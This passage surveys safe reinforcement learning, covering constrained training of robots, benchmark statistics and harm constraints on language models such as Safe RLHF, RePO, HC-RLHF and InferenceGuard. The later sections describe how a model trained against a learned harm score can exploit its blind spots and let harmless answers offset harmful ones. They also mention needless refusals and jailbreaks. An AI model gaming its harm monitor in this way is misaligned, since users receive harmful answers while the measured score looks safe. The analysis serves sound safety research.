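Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced in training are, on average and in the long run, safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires the algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for each value of λ before changing λ, but the version they ran takes only one small step each time. Even under ideal conditions, the theorem does not guarantee that any particular policy, including the last one, meets the safety limit.

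### Filtering the updates of a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues aim to keep every policy close to the limit during training. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, works rather like a safety filter, except that it checks changes to the policy instead of actions. Let V be the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, so that a negative V means there is room to spare. An ordinary algorithm, here PPO, proposes a change to the parameters. RSGF-RL accepts it as a direction ξ only if

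αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and otherwise looks for the nearest direction that satisfies this. The policy then moves by hξ, where h is the step size. The middle term is the predicted change in V, and the last term is a margin for the error in predicting along a straight line.

If the algorithm knows V and its slope exactly and h is small enough, each update guarantees that

V_new ≤ (1 − αh) V.

Suppose αh is 0.1 and the limit is 0.01 falls per run. A policy with 0.006 expected falls has 0.004 to spare, and one update can use up at most a tenth of that, so a training run that starts safe stays safe. A policy that is 0.002 over the limit will be at most 0.0018 over after one update.

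With estimates in place of exact values, V can settle above zero. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, policies that start within the limit never exceed it by more than

ζ + ε + (√m ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)),

where m is the number of parameters, ζ is the bias in the estimate of V, ζ′ is the bias in each component of its slope, ε is the sampling error and L is how fast the slope can change. A policy that starts outside the limit approaches this level over time. The theorem requires small steps, enough runs per update to achieve ε, and a direction that passes the test at every update. The probability of failure grows with the number of updates. A designer who knew all these quantities could tighten her limit by the total and meet the original limit with high probability.

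They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone in simulation. For example, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 m high while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 m while crawling. When walking, it had to limit its lean and keep the centre of pressure within its footprint. The drone had to stay 0.1 m away from the arena's edge and from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. The target was at most a 10% chance of a breach per run for the humanoid and 5% for the drone.

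Training on the chance constraint tended to stall, perhaps because the signal was too sparse, so the experiments used a summed cost for unsafe steps instead, with a small incentive to stay away from the edge of the safe region. Across five random seeds per task, RSGF-RL broke the constraints much less often than plain PPO, with similar reward. On the squatting task, it was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lag. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well there, but only with the right penalty, which depended heavily on the task. The policies ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles.

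These are good results for robots this complicated, but the theorems don't explain them. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments break some of the assumptions and that the guarantees are loose. For squatting, the published settings were an αh of 0.00001 and about 6,000 updates, so the theorem guarantees only that any initial excess shrinks by about 6% over training.

Discounting the summed cost also weakens its link to the chance of a breach. Without discounting, meeting the summed limit would guarantee that the humanoid's chance of a breach is at most 10%. With γ at 0.99 and 500 steps per run, their formula multiplies this bound by about 30, to about 300%, which any policy satisfies.

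The evidence that these robots are safe therefore comes from experiments. To be 95% confident that the real drone breaches its constraint in no more than 5% of flights, its owner would need 59 flights in a row without a breach. If one of those flights breached the constraint, she would need 93 flights in total, with no second breach.

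## What do experiments show about safety achieved and reward lost?

The drone's owner could learn how often it breaches its limits by counting the flights without a breach, but most published comparisons of safe learning methods report averages instead. On the best-known early benchmark, Lagrangian methods brought the average cost close to the limit but achieved only about a third or less of the return of an agent that ignored costs. Safety filters did better in a separate set of tests, with no violations and often a higher return than unfiltered agents. But unsafe behavior brought no extra reward in those tests, so the two results are hard to compare.

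### What the usual scores hide

Ray and colleagues proposed three scores in 2019 for Safety Gym, their set of simulated robot tasks:

- the average return of an episode (one run);
- the average total cost of an episode, which should be at most d;
- the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

Each episode in Safety Gym lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the experiments used a cost limit of 25. Suppose one agent has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode. A second agent has a 1 in 40 chance of being unsafe at every step of an episode, and otherwise has no unsafe steps. Both have an average cost of 25. An evaluator who runs the second agent for 20 episodes has a 60% chance of seeing no unsafe steps, and would then conclude that it causes no harm. With 128 episodes, that chance falls to about 4%.

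The cost rate covers training, which the other two scores leave out if an evaluator calculates them only for the final policy. Ray and colleagues chose to count every unsafe step, including those within the limit, because equal costs usually mean equal risk. A cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes had an average cost of 25, which is the limit. Like net violation, the cost rate lets safe episodes offset dangerous ones, and Ray and colleagues concede that a training run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

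*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out any damage done during training.

### The 2019 results on Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three robots: a simple one that moves on a flat surface, a small car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has three tasks, which are to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things like fragile vases, hazardous patches of ground and moving obstacles. The layout changes every episode, so an agent can't memorise a route. Each combination of robot and task has one version with some hazards and another with many, which makes 18 constrained tasks.

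Ray and colleagues compared PPO and TRPO, which ignore costs, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. TRPO is an older algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The researchers trained each method three times per task, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. The table gives average results relative to PPO, so a score of 1 means the same as PPO.

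| Method | Return, fewer hazards | Return, many hazards | Excess cost, all tasks | Cost rate in training, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Excess cost is the amount by which a policy's average cost exceeds the limit of 25. If PPO had an average cost of 125 on some task, a score of 0.03 would mean a cost of about 28, and a score of 0.59 would mean a cost of about 84. A policy below the limit scores zero, so it can't offset one above the limit.

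Ray and colleagues report that CPO failed to meet the limit fully on "virtually all" tasks, while the Lagrangian methods enforced it "more-or-less reliably", but they don't count how many tasks each method passed. The result contradicted the original CPO experiments, which they attribute to approximation errors that CPO makes on harder tasks. Their version of CPO also lacked the learned prediction of failure that had given the original a safety margin, so the comparison was probably a little unfair to CPO.

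The lost return is harder to interpret. The Lagrangian methods kept 35% to 51% of PPO's return when there were fewer hazards and 13% to 15% when there were many. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a robot that has to go around hazards reaches fewer goals. The rest is return that a better algorithm could have earned within the limit. We can separate the two for the walking robot because we know that the best policy within the limit earns 8, but nobody has worked out the corresponding figure for Safety Gym.

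The results for the Doggo robot suggest that the algorithms caused much of the lost reward. PPO, which ignores the safety limit, trained Doggo to walk and do its tasks, but PPO-Lag earned 0% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lag earned 5%. Both nearly met the limit, which is easy for a robot that accomplishes almost nothing. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that these results aren't the best each method could achieve.

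Training also involved many unsafe steps. The simple robot and the car each trained for 10 million steps, so even a run that averaged exactly the limit would include 250,000 unsafe ones. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement describes the hope of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. None of the tested methods could do that. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard model-free methods that don't reuse old data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

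### Newer benchmarks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on software that still receives updates. It added robots, camera input and new tasks, such as running without exceeding a speed limit, and analysed 16 algorithms in 54 environments. *CSPO* (2026) tested its method on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used eight, with five seeds each.

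In the speed-limit tasks, PPO, which has no safety constraint, produces costs 22 to 38 times the limit of 25. *OmniSafe* (2023) reports costs of 958 with a four-legged robot, 960 with a humanoid and 550 with a one-legged hopper. A method that meets the limit therefore has to change the robot's behaviour a lot.

*OmniSafe* reports a cost of exactly 25.00 for some methods that end an episode when its cost goes outside the allowed range. The score reflects when the episode stopped, so it isn't evidence of perfect control. It would be a fair measure of safety for a robot that can switch itself off without danger, but not for one that could fall if it switched off on a staircase.

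More recently, in *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe learning methods, including PPO with a fixed penalty, PPO-Lag, PID control and Sauté RL, on eight tasks with three levels of difficulty. Their simulator runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. They trained for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Safety Gym used for its simple robot and car. No method was best on all the tasks, so a designer can't assume that the method with the best overall ranking will suit her robot. Learning to act safely from camera images remains "largely unsolved".

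Tomilin and colleagues use ten seeds for most experiments. They found that the uncertainty in their results shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the three seeds used in the 2019 study seem too few. They call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. The best policy often has a true average cost right at the limit, so chance can decide whether it passes. Suppose the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of about 30. The average over 128 episodes then has a standard error of about 2.7, and a policy whose true average is 25 will pass about half the time. To be 95% confident that a policy met the limit, an evaluator would need to see an average of 20.6 or less.

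Benchmarks for learning from records use a similar test. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides a policy's average cost by the limit, so any score up to 1 passes. (It adds a small number to both to avoid dividing by a limit of zero.) *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows this convention, with three training runs and 20 test episodes for each. Its method uses information about which individual states are safe, but the benchmark scores only the average cost of an episode, so the paper doesn't claim that its results show safety in every state.

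This problem affects the whole field. Wachi and colleagues list seven forms of constraint, but these benchmarks mostly test the limit on average total cost. An algorithm that prevented all severe runs would get the same safety score as one that didn't if their average costs were equal.

### Filters on a pendulum and a quadrotor

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested action replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and hovering a quadrotor drone at a fixed point. The drone moved only in a vertical plane and was subject to small random disturbances. On each task, all the filters used the same safe set, so any difference in return came from how they handled rejected actions.

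The researchers combined each filter with five learning algorithms (PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a short list of actions, TD3, SAC and DQN) and trained each combination with ten seeds. As the theory predicts, no filtered agent left the safe set during or after training. Unfiltered agents left it during training and continued to do so even after learning had stabilized.

The table shows quadrotor results for three of the algorithms over 30 test episodes after training. Returns closer to zero are better. The filtered agents here received no penalty for proposing unsafe actions, and "replacement" means a random choice among the approved actions.

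| Learning algorithm | Violation rate, no filter | Return, no filter | Return, replacement | Return, projection | Return, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacement gave the best return on average over all five algorithms, but projection did better with continuous PPO, and masking did better with TD3. The returns varied by as much as 0.16 either way, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. The methods differed less clearly on the pendulum. With TD3, for example, the unfiltered agent and all three filtered ones finished with a return of about −0.07.

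Replacement also changed actions less often than projection. With SAC, the filter changed 5% of actions under replacement and 52% under projection, and with continuous PPO it changed 23% and 47%. One likely reason is that projection leaves the drone near the edge of the safe set. The survey's intervention rate for masking isn't comparable, because it measures the size of the approved range instead of counting corrections.

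A penalty for triggering the filter usually helped. For PPO with a list of actions, it reduced the share of projected actions from 46% to 2% and improved the return from −0.34 to −0.24. When the filter replaced rejected actions with those of a fail-safe controller, the share of replaced actions fell from 41% to 1% and the return rose from −0.34 to −0.19. On average over the five algorithms, the penalised agents even did better than the unfiltered ones. But the penalty slightly lowered the return in some cases, such as from −0.31 to −0.33 for continuous PPO with projection.

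Some experiments had the learning algorithm credit the replacement action instead of the agent's own proposal. With a list of actions, this lowered PPO's return from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter ended up changing 82% of actions instead of 2%. PPO isn't designed to learn from actions that a filter chose. TD3 can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose, and its return barely changed (−0.19 to −0.18).

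The high returns don't prove that strict safety never reduces reward. The drone's task was to stay near a point in the middle of the safe set, so a filter that kept it there also helped it earn reward. In Safety Gym, the quickest way to a goal may go straight through a hazard, and a filter would then have to give up some return too.

### The missing comparison

Neither set of experiments compares approximate and strict methods directly. The unfiltered agents in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* had no safety constraint, and neither Safety Gym's constrained methods nor the seven in *CRAX* include a filter. So we can't tell from these results whether PPO-Lag with a low limit would have kept the quadrotor safe, or how much return the simulated car would have lost with a filter.

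Such a comparison takes a lot of preparation, because a designer has to build a model and a safe set for each robot before she can test a filter on it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that different kinds of filter need a safety check they can all use efficiently, and it calls for common benchmarks on harder tasks. A useful study would train a Lagrangian agent and a filtered agent on the same physical robot, then report the return and every breach from the first day of training. It would also report how long the model took to build, since that is a large part of the work that strict safety requires.

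### What clean test runs can establish

A designer who cares about breaches can at least count them. If a policy breaches its limit in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. With n clean runs she can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate she can't rule out is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

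| Clean runs | Highest breach rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 (one policy in the 2026 study of learning from records) | 13.9% |
| 30 (the quadrotor tests) | 9.5% |
| 128 (Tomilin and colleagues) | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The unfiltered PPO agent that chose from a list of actions had no violations in its 30 quadrotor episodes, so it looked as safe as the filtered agents. But 30 episodes alone can't rule out a violation rate of one episode in eleven.

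If one run in the test breaches the limit, the designer needs 473 runs instead of about 300 to support a breach rate below 1% with 95% confidence. She also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If she keeps testing until the results look good, she will pass unsafe policies more often than that confidence level allows. Choosing the best of several policies causes the same problem. If ten policies each breach the limit in 1% of runs and she tests each one 300 times, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and she will naturally want to deploy that one.

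The same formula applies to training runs. If all three seeds tested produce a safe policy, the method might still produce an unsafe one up to 63% of the time. If all ten do, the figure is 26%. This matters most to people who plan to retrain the agent for each new robot, because they can't rely on having tested the exact policy they will deploy.

The more often a machine runs, the lower its breach rate has to be. If robots fall on 0.1% of their walks, a fleet of 1,000 that each walk once a day would have about one fall a day. This estimate assumes that the test conditions match those in use.

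No number of runs without a violation can rule out a small violation rate, so a claim of strict safety needs a proof and evidence that the proof's assumptions hold. The quadrotor tests provide little such evidence because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded range that the filter was designed for. The absence of violations shows mainly that the researchers implemented the filter correctly. Outdoor measurements are needed to determine whether real gusts stay within that range.

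Testing an assumption has the same statistical limits as testing a policy. If the weakest of 300 braking tests on a car gave 4.2 m/s², the designer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops in those conditions will be at least that strong, but the remaining 1% could be weaker. However, a braking test measures deceleration, while a test drive may show only whether the car crashed. The designer can therefore see how much the results vary and design the filter for 3 m/s² to leave a margin. She can also retrain the agent without repeating the braking tests, because the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. Without a filter, she would have to restart her count of clean runs after every change to the policy.

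## Which kind of safety do constraints on language models give?

Nobody has equations that tell harmful sentences from harmless ones, so researchers who apply safety constraints to language models train a second model to score harm and then limit the score. The best-known method limits the average score over many prompts, which is an expected-cost constraint. This constraint is weaker for language models than for robots because a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one in the average.

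We can treat a language model as an agent whose state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and a run is one complete answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

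### Separate scores for help and harm

If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. An annotator who has to choose the better response overall must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the two separately, and trained one model on each set of judgements. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall verdict.

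The harm model gives a cost C(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Its training sets the probability that people judge answer a more harmful than answer b to

1 / (1 + e^(−(C(x, a) − C(x, b)))).

The annotators also labelled each answer harmful or harmless. Training pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of harmless answers below it, so zero is the boundary between the two.

Dai and colleagues wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

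E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

The paper adds its own d to the cost, so its d is the negative of the limit used here. It enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ.

They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. Annotators found 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. But each round added new annotations, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts it handled badly, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the constraint. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the constraint's effect better. With GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the judge, none of them balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

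### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

The robot's costs were never negative, so a walk without a fall had a cost of zero and could not offset a fall on another walk. Costs in Safe RLHF can go far below zero, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, giving 80 harmless answers with a cost of −3 each and 20 harmful ones with a cost of 12 each. The average cost is zero, so the model meets a limit of zero even though a fifth of its answers are harmful. If training then makes the harmless answers more guarded, at −6 each, the average falls to −2.4, although the 20 harmful answers are as harmful as before.

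Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer. This is expected because λ falls when the average is below the limit, and the model then learns mainly to be helpful.

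### Penalising each harmful answer

Peng and colleagues' remedy, RePO, replaces the cost with max(0, C), so that harmless answers count as zero. The average of max(0, C) is 2.4 for both versions of the 100 answers above, however guarded the harmless ones are. For each batch of answers, the algorithm

1. trains on helpfulness alone wherever C ≤ 0;
2. trains on helpfulness minus λ times the cost wherever C > 0;
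3. raises λ in proportion to the batch's average of max(0, C), up to a maximum.

Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, λ never decreases. Peng and colleagues prove that if λ can grow without bound, the reformulated problem is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every answer.

The theorem is about the problem, though, and the algorithm may not solve it. The average of max(0, C) can't go below zero, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with slack, and the Slater constant is zero. A finite λ may therefore not be enough to enforce the constraint, but the practical algorithm caps λ. A standard language model also gives every token a positive probability, so a harmful answer remains possible unless the software that picks the tokens rules it out.

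The table shows the share of answers that each judge considered safe.

| Training | Alpaca-7B, learned cost | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B, learned cost | Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Alpaca-7B's average cost down to −12.5, far below zero, but 9.4% of its answers still had costs above zero. RePO did better with both judges, which is good evidence that penalising harmful answers one by one helps. The learned-cost columns probably overstate RePO's safety, because RePO trained on the same cost model that scored it. The two judges were also used on different prompts, so the cost model's error doesn't explain the whole gap between 96.1% and 72.0%.

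### Limiting how often harm occurs

A developer may care more about the share of harmful answers than about the sum of their scores. Three works from 2026 move toward addressing this concern.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, uses a scorer to estimate the probability that an answer gives real help with a harmful request. Probabilities can't be negative, so an extra harmless answer can't cancel out a harmful one. If the average score on harmful requests must stay below 0.02, at most 4% of the answers to them can score 0.5 or more. A second limit covers refusals of harmless requests. Without it, a model could meet the first limit by refusing everything.

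*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The new model may not exceed any cost level more often than the reference model does. The paper reports answers that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and similarly helpful. However, the guarantee is only relative to the reference model. If 5% of that model's answers are harmful, the constraint allows the new model to give harmful answers just as often.

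*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to stop a model from losing its safety training when a developer fine-tunes it for a new task. The method uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, instead of reinforcement learning. For a set of prompts with approved answers, the constraint measures how much less likely the model has become to give each approved answer, so it needs no learned harm score. In the main experiments, at most 5% of these answers may lose more than about 10% of their original probability.

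Training can't follow the slope of a simple count of breaches, because the count jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp. If z is the rise in an answer's loss (the negative logarithm of its probability), the answer counts as

max(0, 1 + 10(z − 0.1)).

A rise of 0.05 counts as half a breach and a rise of 0.1 as a whole one. The ramp never undercounts, so if its average is at most 0.05, no more than 5% of the answers breach the threshold. Like RSGF-RL for the humanoid and the drone, the algorithm checks each proposed update and changes it only as much as the constraint requires. The paper reports that the algorithm beat earlier defences on three models when half the fine-tuning data was harmful. The algorithm's guarantee requires exact values, but training uses small random samples, so the paper suggests adding a margin. The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the set. An approved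 answer can become less likely without a harmful one taking its place.

### Attaching a confidence level

Safe RLHF doesn't give the probability that the finished model meets its average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final exam. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately tightened limit. It then scores the model's answers to the prompts it set aside and calculates

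average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of those prompts and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the result is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep her old model.

The chance that the method returns a model whose true average cost is over the limit is at most δ. This is strict feasibility with a stated confidence, but it applies only to the average. The model with 80% of its costs at −6 and 20% at 12 has a standard deviation of 7.2, so with 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound on its average cost is about −2.25. The model passes easily even though a fifth of its answers are harmful, and a larger test would make it more certain to pass.

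δ is also not the chance that a model that passes is over the limit. If δ is 0.1 and every model a developer trains is over the limit, at most 10% of them pass, but all of those that pass are over the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials at that level and saw no failures. By the rule for clean runs, 30 independent trials without a failure would rule out failure rates above 9.5%, which is just enough to support that level, but these trials resampled the same data, so they are somewhat weaker evidence. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time.

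The proof assumes that the average test score is normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. That is a much bigger assumption, since some users look for wordings that get past a model's training.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a system that controls how a language model generates text without changing its weights. It gives each answer a harm budget and tracks how much remains, as Sauté RL does for a robot. The model generates several possible continuations at a time, and a small network, the critic, predicts whether each one will finish within budget and how good the finished answer will be. The system keeps the best continuations and extends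 them. If every continuation looks unsafe, it tries again and bars the tokens in the failed ones.

Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy meets the budget almost surely if exceeding it carries an infinite penalty, costs are never negative, and some policy can avoid the penalty. The second condition matters here because Dai and colleagues' harm model gives negative costs to harmless text. Without a floor at zero, a polite opening could increase the budget left for a harmful ending.

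InferenceGuard searches a limited number of continuations, uses a finite penalty and relies on a critic that can be wrong. With a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers within budget, and 100% of those from Beaver-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. "Almost surely" therefore describes only the ideal policy. Returning a fixed refusal when the search fails would prevent most of the remaining violations, much as a fail-safe controller does for a car. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work.

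### Safety while the model is training

Harmful answers during training may reach only the annotators, so most of this work concerns the finished model. When a model trains on live human feedback, however, those answers can reach the people using it. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a Lagrangian method that learns directly from people's preferences over continuing conversations, without a reward model, and proves that it converges. Methods of this kind may run slightly altered versions of the model to see which ones people prefer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires those versions to meet the harm constraints too, and proves that they do with high probability.

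Safety during training is now a practical concern for AI developers. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer could also have to present a safety case before such a run continues, although *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

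### Errors in the harm score

The safety guarantees of RePO, HC-RLHF and InferenceGuard all apply to a learned score. If the score is wrong, a model can satisfy the guarantee and still cause harm.

The scores are wrong fairly often. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a harm model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of answers correctly as harmful or harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training by comparison, which forces the model to rank one of two harmless answers as worse. It gives examples of safe answers that Safe RLHF's model scored as unsafe, an error that makes a language model needlessly cautious.

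Another problem with HC-RLHF is that nothing in its training makes its limit, zero, the boundary of harm. Chittepu and colleagues train their harm model only on comparisons, without the harmful and harmless labels. Comparisons depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero therefore has no clear meaning until someone checks the scores against labelled answers.

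The scorer can also miss harmful answers. Suppose a model would give harmful answers to 500 of 1,000 prompts, and the scorer misses 10% of those answers. A system that blocks everything the scorer flags will still let 50 harmful answers through, while its safety rate as measured by the scorer is 100%. Training against the score can make this worse, because the model learns to write whatever earns reward without raising the score, including the kinds of harm the scorer misses.

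*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, separates harms that the designer never specified from harms that the model underestimates. Better training data may fix an underestimate, but more labels of the same sort won't help with a kind of harm that no annotator considered.

HC-RLHF's final test could avoid some of these errors because its statistics work with any measurement. A developer could have people label the model's test answers and set a limit on the share they call harmful. Labelling would be slow and expensive, and people also disagree about harm, but the model would not have been trained against those particular judgements.

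I think constraints are still worth having because they make the trade-off between helpfulness and harm explicit. With a single reward, annotators make the trade-off in their heads, and nobody can easily change it afterwards. With a constraint, the developer chooses a limit that others can question, and she can tighten it without collecting new labels. The multiplier also measures how much helpfulness the model loses for each unit of harm it avoids. But the limit has to be in terms that users and others outside the project can understand and debate, such as "at most 2% harmful help and 5% needless refusals" rather than an average cost of −3.
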